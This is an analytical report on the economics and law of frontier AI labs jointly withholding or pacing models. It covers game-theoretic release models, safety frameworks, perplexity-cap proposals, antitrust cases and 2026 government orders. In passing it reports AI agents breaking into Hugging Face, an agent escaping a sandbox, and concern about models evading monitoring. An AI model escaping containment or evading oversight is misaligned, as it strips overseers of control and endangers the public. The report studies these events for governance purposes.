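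A lab's strategy in this game is a rule for when to release, given how far its own public model and its rival's have fallen behind the best available. In equilibrium, neither lab can do better by changing its rule while the other keeps its own. The researchers compare this outcome with the one a cartel would choose to maximise the two labs' joint profit, and with the one a planner would choose if it also counted the benefit to customers. The table gives each lab's releases per year.

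| Cost of a release, as a percentage of annual market revenue | Competing labs | Cartel | Planner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.4 | 6 | 4 | 12 |
| 0.6 | 4 | 3 | 12 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 3 | 12 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 4 |
| 6 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 4 |

Anthropic and OpenAI together had about $27 billion of revenue in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, a cost of 0.6 percent of revenue is about $650 million a year, and a cost of 4 percent is about $4.3 billion. When the cost is between 1 and 3 percent, the game has no equilibrium of this kind, because each lab keeps wanting to change its rule in response to the other's.

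At a cost of 0.6 percent, the cartel releases a model every four months instead of every three. At 4 percent, it releases one about every nine months instead of every eight. Commercial collusion alone therefore slows releases but doesn't stop them. The cartel's members have no reason to take customers from each other, but they would still lose customers to open-weight models if they let their products get too old.

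The competing labs never release in the same month. When releases are cheap, each lab waits a month or two after its rival's release and then takes the lead. When they are expensive, it waits five or six months. The labs take turns because a lab gains more market share from a lead than it loses from an equal deficit. Economists call this race to release first a preemption game.

Real labs may respond faster than the labs in the game. Anthropic's median frontier release on OpenRouter came one week after a rival's. Rivals launched 22 frontier versions in 116 weeks, about one every five weeks, so a one-week gap is shorter than chance would suggest. Anthropic's eight releases are too few to be sure, however. Since no lab can train a frontier model in a week, Anthropic must have had finished models ready if it was responding to its rivals.

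The game counts training as part of the cost of a release, but a lab withholding a finished model has already paid for training, so it has more reason to release than the table suggests. Labs in the game also can't match a rival's release with a model weaker than their best. And they don't benefit from using a model internally or fear disaster. Internal benefits or fear of disaster could each make a real group of labs withhold for much longer than this cartel would.

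### How quickly rivals have to respond

Labs make this choice again every month, so a lab that releases today has to consider how its rivals will respond. The expected response can make withholding worthwhile even in a prisoner's dilemma.

Let *w* be a lab's monthly payoff when all the labs withhold, *p* its payoff when all release, and *d* its payoff when it releases alone. The discount factor δ is how much a payoff next month is worth compared with the same payoff now. Suppose all the labs withhold until one releases its model, and the others release theirs *k* months later and never withhold again.

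A lab that keeps withholding gets *w* every month, which is worth *w*/(1 − δ) today. If it deviates, it gets *d* for *k* months and *p* from then on, which is worth [*d*(1 − δᵏ) + *p*δᵏ]/(1 − δ). Withholding is at least as good if

*w* ≥ *d*(1 − δᵏ) + *p*δᵏ

which rearranges to

δᵏ ≥ (*d* − *w*)/(*d* − *p*)

The top of the fraction is what a lab gains each month until its rivals respond, and the bottom is how far its payoff falls when they do. The labs also need *w* to be greater than *p*, because otherwise rivals' releases would be no punishment.

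With the payoffs from the prisoner's dilemma (*w* = 10, *p* = 8, *d* = 16), the threshold is 6/8, or 0.75. If δ is 0.94, then δ⁴ is 0.78 and δ⁵ is 0.73, so rivals have to respond within four months. Deviating is worth as much as a steady 9.75 a month if they take four months and 10.13 if they take five, compared with 10 from withholding.

The answer depends a lot on the payoffs:

| Payoffs | Threshold | Longest response that still deters, in months |
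| --- | --- | --- |
| *w* = 10, *p* = 8, *d* = 16 | 0.75 | 4 |
| Joint release is worse (*p* = 6) | 0.60 | 8 |
| Joint release is better (*p* = 9) | 0.86 | 2 |
| Releasing alone is better (*d* = 24) | 0.88 | 2 |

In a stag hunt, *d* is less than *w*, so a lab that trusts its rivals to withhold gains nothing by releasing its own model, however slowly they would respond.

Slow customers make less difference than one might expect, because they delay both what a lab gains by releasing alone and what it loses when its rivals respond.

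Rivals don't have to keep releasing forever to deter a lab from releasing first. If they respond within a month, four months of open competition are enough, and then everyone can go back to withholding. Closed labs can do this because they can take a model off sale, though customers who had built products on it would be unhappy.

Labs seem able to respond within four months. In the spring of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each followed the other's announcement with a new model within seven weeks.

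A harder problem is that rivals may not want to respond. Suppose B is withholding its model because it thinks the model could help someone cause a disaster. If A releases a similar model, B may still think a second release would make things worse. If A can predict this, it can release its model and keep getting 16. A lab that withholds purely out of caution may therefore be bad at deterring others, unless it can respond with something safer, such as a version with strong filters.

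### More labs, unequal labs and an end to the race

Holding back together is harder with more labs, because each lab gets a smaller share of the benefit from cooperating and could take customers from more rivals by releasing alone. Suppose four labs divide what two used to, so that *w* is 5 and *p* is 4, while a lab that releases alone still gets 16. The threshold then rises to 0.92, and rivals have to respond within a month.

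With more labs, there is also a greater chance that one of them releases for reasons of its own, such as a cash crisis or a new chief executive. If each rival has a 2 percent chance of doing so in any month, the chance that none does so within a year is 78 percent with one rival and 23 percent with six. Only rivals with a comparable model count, and there may be far fewer of them than there are companies that build AI.

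If the labs are unequal, the condition has to hold for each of them separately. A newcomer with a very strong model and few customers might get 3 from joint withholding, 2.5 from joint release and 12 from releasing alone. Its threshold is 0.95, so at a δ of 0.94 even a response within a month wouldn't deter it. A lab that is short of money may also have to value this year's revenue far above next year's, which lowers its δ. OpenAI, whose revenue covers less than half its costs, has more reason to be impatient than Anthropic or Google.

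A lab with a δ of 0.94 a month is very impatient by ordinary business standards, since it values a payoff a year away at less than half as much as one today. Zhang and colleagues' release game uses a δ of 0.9 a year, or about 0.991 a month. At that rate, rivals could take 32 months to answer. But δ also has to allow for the chance that the race ends, perhaps because one lab pulls far ahead or a government takes over the decision. If labs think there is a 5 percent chance of this each month, δ falls from 0.991 to about 0.94. If they think the chance is 10 percent, rivals have to answer within two months, and at 25 percent even one month is too long. Labs that expect AI R&D automation to settle the race soon are therefore less likely to hold back together.

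In a prisoner's dilemma with a known end date, joint withholding can break down completely. Nobody can punish a release in the last month, so everyone releases then. Labs therefore have nothing to lose by releasing a month earlier, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier month, back to the present. In a stag hunt, labs that trust each other can keep withholding until the end.

Joint withholding can also weaken over time if the labs keep developing. Their internal models improve while their public ones don't, so a lab that deviates has more to offer customers. With three equal labs and the demand estimates used above, a lab that was alone in releasing its best model would eventually take 46 percent of the market if it did so after three and a half months of joint withholding, 66 percent if after seven months and 86 percent if after a year. Labs could slow this by releasing somewhat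 better models together, but each would then have to judge whether a rival's new model was a reasonable update or a deviation.

### What rivals can see

Rivals can't respond to a deviation until they notice it. They notice a public release the same day, and can buy access to test the model themselves. In that case, *k* is only the time they need to get their own models on sale.

A lab could instead sell its best model secretly to a few large companies. If this raised its payoff to 12 rather than 16, the threshold would be 0.5 and rivals would have 11 months to find out and respond. That may be long enough, since news of a much better model tends to spread. But the labs get most of their revenue from a few big customers, so a few secret contracts might give a lab much of the benefit of a public release.

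Faster internal development is even harder to detect. A lab could withhold its model like everyone else while using all its computers to build the next one, and its rivals might not find out until it released a model they couldn't match.

### When two labs would slow development

Slowing development is a different choice from withholding a finished model. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two firms that care only about profit would slow down without a government forcing them to. They wrote the paper soon after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for labs to develop AI slowly enough for safety research to keep up.

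Each firm in their model chooses a speed of development between 0, which is a pause, and 1, which is full speed. Safety advances at a fixed speed *g* between those two. If the more capable firm gets ahead of safety, it creates a risk of a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits. Until then, a firm with capability *A* and a rival with capability *B* earns

e^(α*A* − β*B*)

where α measures how much a firm gains from its own progress and β how much it loses from its rival's. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more if they advance together.

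Both firms can race at full speed, or they can pace themselves by staying level with safety. What they do depends on the effective hazard, which is roughly the rate at which disaster would strike if they raced:

| Effective hazard | What the firms can settle into |
| --- | --- |
| Below (1 − *g*)(α − β) | Racing |
| Between the two cutoffs | Racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − *g*)α | Pacing |

A firm that slows from full speed to *g* gives up profit growth of (1 − *g*)(α − β) if its rival slows too, and (1 − *g*)α if its rival keeps racing. So when the hazard is above the lower cutoff, slowing is worthwhile if the rival also slows, and above the higher cutoff it is worthwhile even if the rival keeps racing. Faster safety research lowers both cutoffs because slowing then means giving up less growth.

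The middle range is much like a stag hunt. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, α is 2, β is 1 and *g* is one half, so the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1, and the hazard of 0.9 falls between them. One firm has a small lead. If it slows down and its rival starts pacing after catching up, both stay safe. If its rival races throughout, slowing down is worth 0.3396 per unit of the leader's current profit, compared with 0.3448 for racing from the start. So the leader should slow down only if it expects its rival to stop racing.

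In this version of the model, each firm sees immediately if the other speeds up. This is the *k* = 0 case of the repeated game, where δᵏ is 1 and joint restraint holds as long as the labs prefer it to joint release. Fudenberg and Koh find the same for development, where the threat of racing is enough to keep both firms pacing in the middle range.

They then add a lag between building a model and deploying it, during which the rival can't see it. A firm can now race secretly during the lag and have a lead it can keep by the time its rival finds out. When the hazard is in the middle range, pacing survives only if the lag is short enough. With the same values, a discount rate of 3 and a constant hazard, their formula gives a maximum lag of 0.61 units of time at a hazard of 0.9, and 0.09 at a hazard of 0.6. The units are arbitrary, but in this example reducing the hazard by a third cuts the longest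 workable lag by about six sevenths. If the hazard is above the higher cutoff, the firms can keep pacing however long the lag is.

A long delay before deployment is much the same as a large gap between a lab's internal and public models. When labs withhold their models for longer, each learns later what the others have built, which makes it harder for them to slow development. If they all withhold together, they could release little to the public while still racing in private.

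Fudenberg and Koh suggest that labs reveal their internal progress before deployment, for example by letting in outside evaluators such as METR, which tests frontier models. A rival would then learn about a secret acceleration in time to respond, even if neither lab released anything. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, published in October, also asks governments to help with monitoring and coordination.

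In the model, an undeployed AI system earns nothing and harms nobody. But labs use unreleased systems for research, and some of those systems broke into Hugging Face. Racing in secret is therefore more rewarding and more dangerous than it is in the model, and it isn't obvious which effect would matter more to a lab.

### Promises that depend on rivals

In voluntary safety frameworks, labs have said when they will hold back models and what safeguards dangerous models need. Some of these promises depend on what other labs do.

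OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) requires adequate safeguards before OpenAI deploys a model with "High" capability in an area such as hacking or biology. A "Critical" model needs them during development as well. However, OpenAI may reduce its safeguards if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has built or released such a model without comparable ones. It would have to judge that the change didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

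Fortune (2025) took this to mean that OpenAI might release a model with critical risk if a rival had already released a similar one. The clause allows that, but it changes only the safeguards OpenAI requires and doesn't commit the company to releasing anything. OpenAI's announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), mentions only a rival's release, but under the full text, a rival could also trigger the clause by developing a model and keeping it internal.

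*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company was rewriting the framework in August 2026. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* rated Astra as the company's first Critical model because of its hacking abilities. It still linked to the April 2025 announcement.

According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic had made an unconditional promise to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level of capability. It dropped that promise in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in making "unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

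The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company to delaying development and deployment in two situations. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model, it will delay its own until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will delay until its safety measures are at least as good as theirs. Under the policy, a model is highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost, or if it plausibly helped double the pace of AI progress.

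These promises differ most when a lab can't tell what its rivals are doing. OpenAI promises to keep its safeguards unless it can confirm that a rival has been careless. Anthropic commits to a delay only if it has good evidence that its rivals are behind or careful. If the evidence is poor, OpenAI's promise still holds, while Anthropic is free to decide case by case. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other situations, and it held back Mythos Preview though its policy didn't require it.

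If every lab copied Anthropic's promise to match careful rivals, they would be in something like a stag hunt. Each would keep its promise whether all of them were careful or none were. If every lab copied OpenAI's clause instead, none could use it to reduce safeguards until a lab broke its own rules or an outsider released a poorly protected model. The others could then reduce their safeguards, but would have to keep them stronger than that developer's.

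Google DeepMind took a position close to Anthropic's in its *Frontier Safety Framework* of February 2025, saying that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Semafor reports that the chief executives of both companies have more recently suggested that no AI company can slow down alone without help from regulators.

None of these clauses would deter a rival much. OpenAI says it "could" adjust its safeguards, so a rival that releases a dangerous model can't be sure of any response. Rigorous confirmation would also take time, which would lengthen *k*. The clauses may still help by reassuring rivals. In the stag hunt above, a lab needs to be at least 80 percent sure that its rival will withhold before it withholds too, and a public promise could make it more confident.

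That confidence depends on the promise lasting. Anthropic revised its policy four times between February and July 2026, mostly in minor ways. Its board must approve changes, but the company can publish a new version on the day it takes effect, so a rival relying on the old one might get no warning.

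## Agreements between labs to hold back, and competition law

Labs that can't rely on each other's published policies could make an agreement instead. In the second half of 2026, people at OpenAI and Anthropic proposed several joint limits. Most would slow the development of new models rather than keep finished ones off the market. In the United States, labs that agreed to such limits could face antitrust cases.

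### Proposals from inside the labs

In July 2026, employees of several leading labs signed a statement about the "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" AI development. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports 1,134 signatories. They asked the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). This is the argument from competition applied to development. The limit they wanted would affect how labs use their own models for research, but it wouldn't stop anyone from selling a model.

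In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly. AI had begun to speed up its own development that summer, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face had shown how badly a group of AI systems could behave. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months, a similar group could be capable of taking over the entire internet.

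Under Amodei's plan, each lab would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Anthropic promised to do this regardless of what its rivals did. Labs in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, and their governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian governments. Labs would take enough time to make their models safe, and the evaluators would confirm that they had. Amodei says this doesn't mean halting training.

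Such a wait could apply to a model's release, its internal use or both. If it applied only to release, labs could keep racing in private.

OpenAI's proposal came in two parts. On 22 November its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, suggested that labs compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the *N* words that actually come next the probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, then

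perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*_N)^(−1/*N*)

Labs would agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and wouldn't train a model past a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A model that gives every correct word a one-in-ten chance has a perplexity of 10. Researchers often use its logarithm, called the loss.

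Eight days later, Altman and Brockman endorsed the measure in their call for shared limits on capability. The limits would loosen as safety methods improved and as people's own abilities grew. Constantin notes that they didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check that labs obeyed it, or what would happen to a lab that didn't.

### What perplexity misses

Anthropic's chief science officer replied for the company on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but objected to basing a limit on loss. Labs measure loss after pretraining, so it doesn't reflect what a model later learns from reinforcement learning.

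凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) gives Kaplan's examples of models whose loss did not match their capability. GPT-4o and o1 had nearly the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on a combined measure of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but also scored lower, at 137 against 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

Kaplan also thinks labs could easily cheat by changing how they train a model so that its loss looks worse while its abilities stay the same. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example. A model that never writes the letter Z gives some correct words a probability of zero, so its perplexity is infinite, yet it could still be extremely capable. Auditors would notice that trick, but they might struggle to tell a subtler one, such as an unusual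 way of splitting text into tokens, from honest research.

Kaplan also worries that labs would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which may carry a greater risk of misbehaviour. Anthropic uses thousands of training environments for it, and has evidence that flawed environments contributed to recent incidents. Kaplan would also track a finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research.

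A cap on perplexity could still slow progress a good deal. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimates that open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity have improved about 52 percent as fast as the best open-weight models overall. A cap would at most halve the speed of progress if closed labs' models follow the same pattern, though Ivanov doubts anyone can assume they do.

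Larsen and colleagues support the proposal for this reason, provided that a reasonable third party judges whether labs comply. They worry most that labs would keep discovering better training methods they weren't allowed to use. If one lab then broke the limit, or if the methods leaked, capabilities could jump. Jointly delaying the deployment of finished models creates the same problem.

The table shows what each proposal would restrict.

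| Proposal | Training | Internal use | Release |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Employees, July | Slowed where AI automates it | Limited for AI research | No limit |
| Amodei, September | Slowed | Possibly delayed | Possibly delayed |
| OpenAI, November | Capped until safeguards are ready | No separate limit | No separate limit |
| Kaplan, December | Capped using more measures | Measured by its effect on research speed | No separate limit |

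None of these agreements is mainly a promise to withhold models. Under a cap on training, labs could still compete as hard as ever to release everything they were allowed to build. The public would be safer because no lab would have a more dangerous model to sell. But secret training is harder to detect than a release, so a training cap needs inspectors more than a promise to withhold does.

### What American law forbids

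Section 1 of the Sherman Act, passed in 1890, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. The government can prosecute companies and executives who break it, and customers can sue for three times what they lost.

A lab can't break Section 1 on its own, and two labs can behave alike without breaking it if each decides for itself. If Anthropic withholds a model because it fears hackers, and OpenAI sees this and decides to do the same, lawyers call it parallel conduct. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that plaintiffs can't proceed with a lawsuit if they allege only parallel conduct. Labs are therefore fairly safe from Section 1 claims if each holds back because it prefers to do so when its rivals do.

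However, an agreement doesn't have to be written down. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), a cinema chain sent eight film distributors a letter that named all eight and asked them to put restrictions on cheaper cinemas. The distributors did so. Nobody proved that they had talked to each other, but the Supreme Court found a conspiracy because each knew that the others had received the same request and that the plan depended on all of them taking part.

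Courts treat some kinds of agreements as automatically illegal ("per se"), including agreements between competitors to fix prices or limit output. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against any benefits to it.

An agreement among labs not to sell their best models looks a lot like a limit on output. The labs would ask the court to apply the rule of reason, since courts usually treat only familiar kinds of arrangements as automatically illegal, and no court has much experience with AI safety agreements. But the labs could still lose under that rule, because it doesn't let a judge simply weigh lost sales against a lower risk of disaster.

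In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that cheap engineering would be dangerous. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition was bad for safety, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. In 1986 the Court upheld a ruling under the rule of reason against Indiana dentists who had agreed not to send patients' X-rays to insurers, which they said protected patients. Labs that agreed to hold back their models would, like the dentists, be agreeing not to provide something their customers wanted.

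Labs could try to argue that safety helps competition, for example because businesses will buy more AI if they trust it. That argument supports agreeing on a shared test for dangerous behaviour better than it supports agreeing to keep a model off the market.

### From announcements to promises

The legal risk depends a lot on what the labs actually do.

| What labs do | Is it an agreement? | Legal risk |
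| --- | --- | --- |
| One lab announces that it will withhold its model | No | Low |
| Rivals tell each other their release dates | Not necessarily | High if they do it privately |
| Rivals write a shared safety standard | Usually | Moderate, depending on its effects |
| Rivals promise each other to withhold | Yes | Highest |

A lab takes a greater legal risk if it uses an announcement to invite rivals to follow. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law alongside the Justice Department, can act against an invitation even if nobody accepts it. It did so in 2006 against Valassis, a printer of newspaper inserts, whose managers had used a call with investors to propose an end to a price war. Anthropic didn't ask OpenAI to do anything when it announced that it would limit Claude Mythos. Amodei did ask rivals to coordinate in his September essay, though he said some forms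 of coordination would need the government's support.

Exchanging release dates could help labs avoid launching against each other, and a court might treat the exchange as evidence of an agreement to do so. The loss figures that OpenAI and Anthropic published are less sensitive, because they are public and describe models already trained. Pachocki nevertheless admitted that the figures give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position.

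A shared safety standard is easier to defend than a cap on capability, as long as any lab that meets the standard can sell whatever it likes. The standard might specify how to test a model for hacking skills and what filters the model needs. A cap prevents a lab from offering customers a better model even if the lab has made it safe.

Kaplan describes Pachocki's idea as one that labs could adopt "individually", and acting individually would help them legally. But they would adopt the same limits after discussing them in public, and each would have little reason to follow them unless it expected the others to. The distributors in *Interstate Circuit* were in much the same position.

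### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They want to represent paying subscribers across the country. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) sets out their case. Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all publicly supported Amodei's proposals on the day the essay appeared. The plaintiffs say the companies made an illegal agreement to slow down, largely through these public statements, and that the agreement makes subscriptions less valuable because the models will improve more slowly.

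According to Huamani, they trace the coordination to the July statement. They object to labs replacing "individual accountability" with "collective restraint". They don't object if a lab slows down by itself, or if labs ask the government for regulation or even for an exemption from competition law.

The companies did not immediately respond to requests for comment. The case is still in its early stages, and they have several possible defences. They can argue that supporting an idea on social media isn't the same as promising to carry it out. Altman's reply supports that argument, since he welcomed consistent federal safety requirements without accepting any particular limit. A long line of Supreme Court cases also protects companies that jointly lobby the government, even when they want it to restrict competition. That protection should cover most of the July statement, which was also signed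 by individual employees.

The plaintiffs would have a stronger case if the labs had slowed down together afterwards in a way that would have made no sense for any of them acting alone. OpenAI did pause some training later in September, but Constantin reports that this was after an agent escaped from a sandbox. The escape gave OpenAI a reason to pause regardless of what its rivals did.

The subscribers also have to show that they lost something. If the labs had agreed to delay a model by three months, the subscribers would need to show that the labs would otherwise have released it to ordinary subscribers at the same price, and then put a value on three months of better answers. Business customers with large bills might find this easier. The suit could still make labs more cautious, because defending a national class action is expensive even for a company that expects to win.

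### Whether labs need a waiver

Amodei expected a legal problem. According to Fortune, the essay asked the government to issue a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", which it could do without joining the conversations. Altman answered that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption or new legislation to start work.

Both may be right, because they seem to be discussing different activities. Labs can share research on how to stop agents escaping from sandboxes, or be inspected by the same evaluators, without agreeing to sell less. They would need more legal protection to agree on how fast to improve their models or when to release them.

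Some people in the industry wanted a much broader protection than the one in Amodei's essay. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies approached both Congress and regulators about a broad antitrust exemption for a coordinated slowdown. By "moat-digging", the administration meant that the companies would be protecting themselves from new competitors. The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, questioned the sincerity of companies that ask for more regulation and for exemptions at the same time, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Some senators, however, had tried to add an exemption to the annual defence bill, according to Gold (2026), *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*.

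Critics outside government shared Ferguson's suspicion. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse and argue that labs can arrange safety talks without one. The suspicion doesn't depend on anyone lying, because a lab can sincerely fear its own models and still gain from a rule that holds back rivals that are catching up.

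In November, the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby group, asked a panel of competition law experts about agreements to slow or coordinate the rollout of new AI capabilities. Most of those quoted in the Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption from competition law but wanted guidance from the agencies. Several doubted that Congress would write a good exemption, and one recalled that industries have often used safety as cover for anticompetitive standards. Another, citing the engineers' case, thought the agencies couldn't properly weigh competition against safety at all. A respondent who opposed any exemption wanted the government to regulate frontier AI directly, arguing that the big developers' incentives weren't keeping people safe.

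The experts mentioned business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it currently intends to challenge a plan. Miller also argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that labs have more room to cooperate than the debate suggests, through existing routes that offer different degrees of protection. But a business review letter doesn't stop customers from suing, so it wouldn't have prevented the subscribers' case. An act of Congress could stop such suits. The Defense Production Act already gives companies a defence against antitrust suits when they carry out a voluntary agreement that the government has approved for national defence, though officials would have to want such an agreement.

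The law may become clearer soon. The Justice Department and the FTC are revising their guidelines on collaboration between competitors, last issued in 2000, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). OpenAI's position has some of the same tension as the law, because in the statement that called for shared limits, OpenAI also credited competition with driving progress and helping to prevent a concentration of power.

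### American carmakers and pollution controls

Competitors have agreed to hold back technology before. In January 1969, the US Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association for conspiring to delay pollution controls on cars. The department alleged that the conspiracy began in 1953 or earlier. In 1955 the companies agreed to share their patents on pollution controls without royalties, so a company that invented a better device couldn't keep it from the others. The department alleged that they also agreed to install new devices only on dates they had all accepted.

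One device returned escaping gases to the engine instead of letting them into the air. The government said the companies could have fitted it to cars nationwide for the 1962 model year, but agreed in 1961 to wait until 1963. In 1964 they allegedly agreed to keep exhaust controls off cars sold in California until the 1967 model year.

The second delay failed because of companies outside the agreement. California required exhaust controls on new cars once the state had approved at least two suitable devices, and in June 1964 it approved four, all from those companies. The carmakers then fitted their own controls for the 1966 model year.

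The wider arrangement lasted about fifteen years, until the government sued. The companies settled without a trial, admitting nothing and paying no fine. The consent decree, which a federal court in Los Angeles entered in October 1969, banned them from conspiring to hold back pollution controls and ended the patent agreement.

The carmakers had less reason to break their agreement than AI labs would. A cleaner exhaust mostly benefits people outside the car, so a company that fitted one early would have paid for it without attracting many more buyers. It would also have shown regulators what was possible, and they might then have required it of every carmaker. An AI lab that released its best model early could expect to take many of its rivals' customers. The carmakers' fifteen years is therefore a poor guide to how long labs could hold back together. The outsiders' role in California is more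 relevant, since an agreement among closed labs would leave out open-weight developers.

### German carmakers and diesel exhaust

On 8 July 2021, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler to limit competition over cleaner diesel cars. The companies used a liquid called AdBlue to remove nitrogen oxides from exhaust. A car with a bigger tank can use more AdBlue before it needs a refill, so it can clean its exhaust more thoroughly. The Commission found that the companies had agreed on tank sizes and on how far a car should go between refills, and had shared sensitive information about how much AdBlue their cars would use. Each company then knew the others wouldn't compete by cleaning exhaust better than the law required.

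The companies had agreed only to limit technical development, not to fix prices or divide up customers. The Commission had never punished a cartel for that alone, so it reduced the fines by 20 percent. It also told the companies which parts of their cooperation were acceptable, such as standardising the tank's filler neck and discussing quality standards for AdBlue. Labs that want to cooperate could draw a similar line between agreeing on how to test models and agreeing on how good the models may be.

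The Commission found that the arrangement lasted from June 2009 to October 2014. It ended three years before inspectors visited the companies, so the inspections can't have stopped it. Daimler told the Commission about the cartel and avoided a fine of about €727 million. Competition law thus gives members of a secret agreement another way to deviate, because the first to confess can escape punishment while its rivals pay fines.

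European law would also matter to AI labs, because they sell their models in Europe and an American waiver wouldn't protect them there. The European rules allow some agreements that promote technical progress if customers get a fair share of the benefit, so a lab would have to explain how holding back a model benefits the customers who can't use it.

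## Government rules that delay every lab's release

A government can make every lab hold back, whether or not the labs trust each other. Because the labs don't need an agreement among themselves, they also avoid most of the antitrust risk. In the prisoner's dilemma between two labs, each gets 10 if both withhold, and a lab that releases alone gets 16. A penalty of more than 6 for releasing makes withholding the better choice for each lab, whatever the other does. Officials could easily catch offenders, because a lab can't sell a model to the public in secret.

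A delay that covers only one lab has a very different effect from one that covers every lab. The table uses demand estimates from OpenRouter to give a rough idea of the difference. It starts with three equal labs, with open-weight models as the outside option, and shows where market shares would settle if one lab, or all three, stayed three months behind schedule.

| Who is three months late | Late lab's share | Share of each lab on time | Open-weight share |
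| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody | – | 27% | 19% |
| One lab | 15% | 31% | 22% |
| All three labs | 23% | – | 32% |

If only one of the three labs releases late, it loses 12 percentage points and each of its rivals gains 4. If all three are late, each loses about 4 points, all to open-weight models. A rule that delays all three therefore removes most of the loss from holding back, while a lab that is the only one ordered to wait bears the full loss and its rivals gain. In June 2026 the US government issued an order against one lab, and two weeks later it asked a second to hold back.

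### The June orders

On 2 June, President Donald Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which told security agencies to design a voluntary system for reviewing powerful models. The National Security Agency would use classified tests of hacking skill to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer could then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before offering it to other trusted partners, and could work with the government to choose those partners. The order says it doesn't authorise mandatory licensing.

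The 30 days come before a limited release, so the public could wait much longer. An earlier draft of the order allowed up to 90 days, and some people in the industry wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. The order doesn't stop a lab from using the model internally while the government tests it.

Events soon overtook the voluntary system.

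| Date in 2026 | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department bars foreign nationals from both models, and Anthropic withdraws them |
| 26 June | The government lets some US organisations use Mythos 5 again; OpenAI starts a limited preview of GPT-5.6 |
| 30 June | The Commerce Department lifts its controls |
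| 1 July | Fable 5 goes back on sale |
| 8 July | Axios reports that the government has cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch |

The Commerce Department's order covered foreigners inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the company would have to switch off both models for everyone because it couldn't reliably tell which customers were foreign. Its older models stayed on sale.

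The department hadn't published its legal reasoning. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) thinks the department probably relied on export rules that let it impose a licence requirement by letter, without public consultation. It had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but the government had never enforced export controls on access to an AI model. Rozenshtein doubts that using a model over the internet clearly counts as an export.

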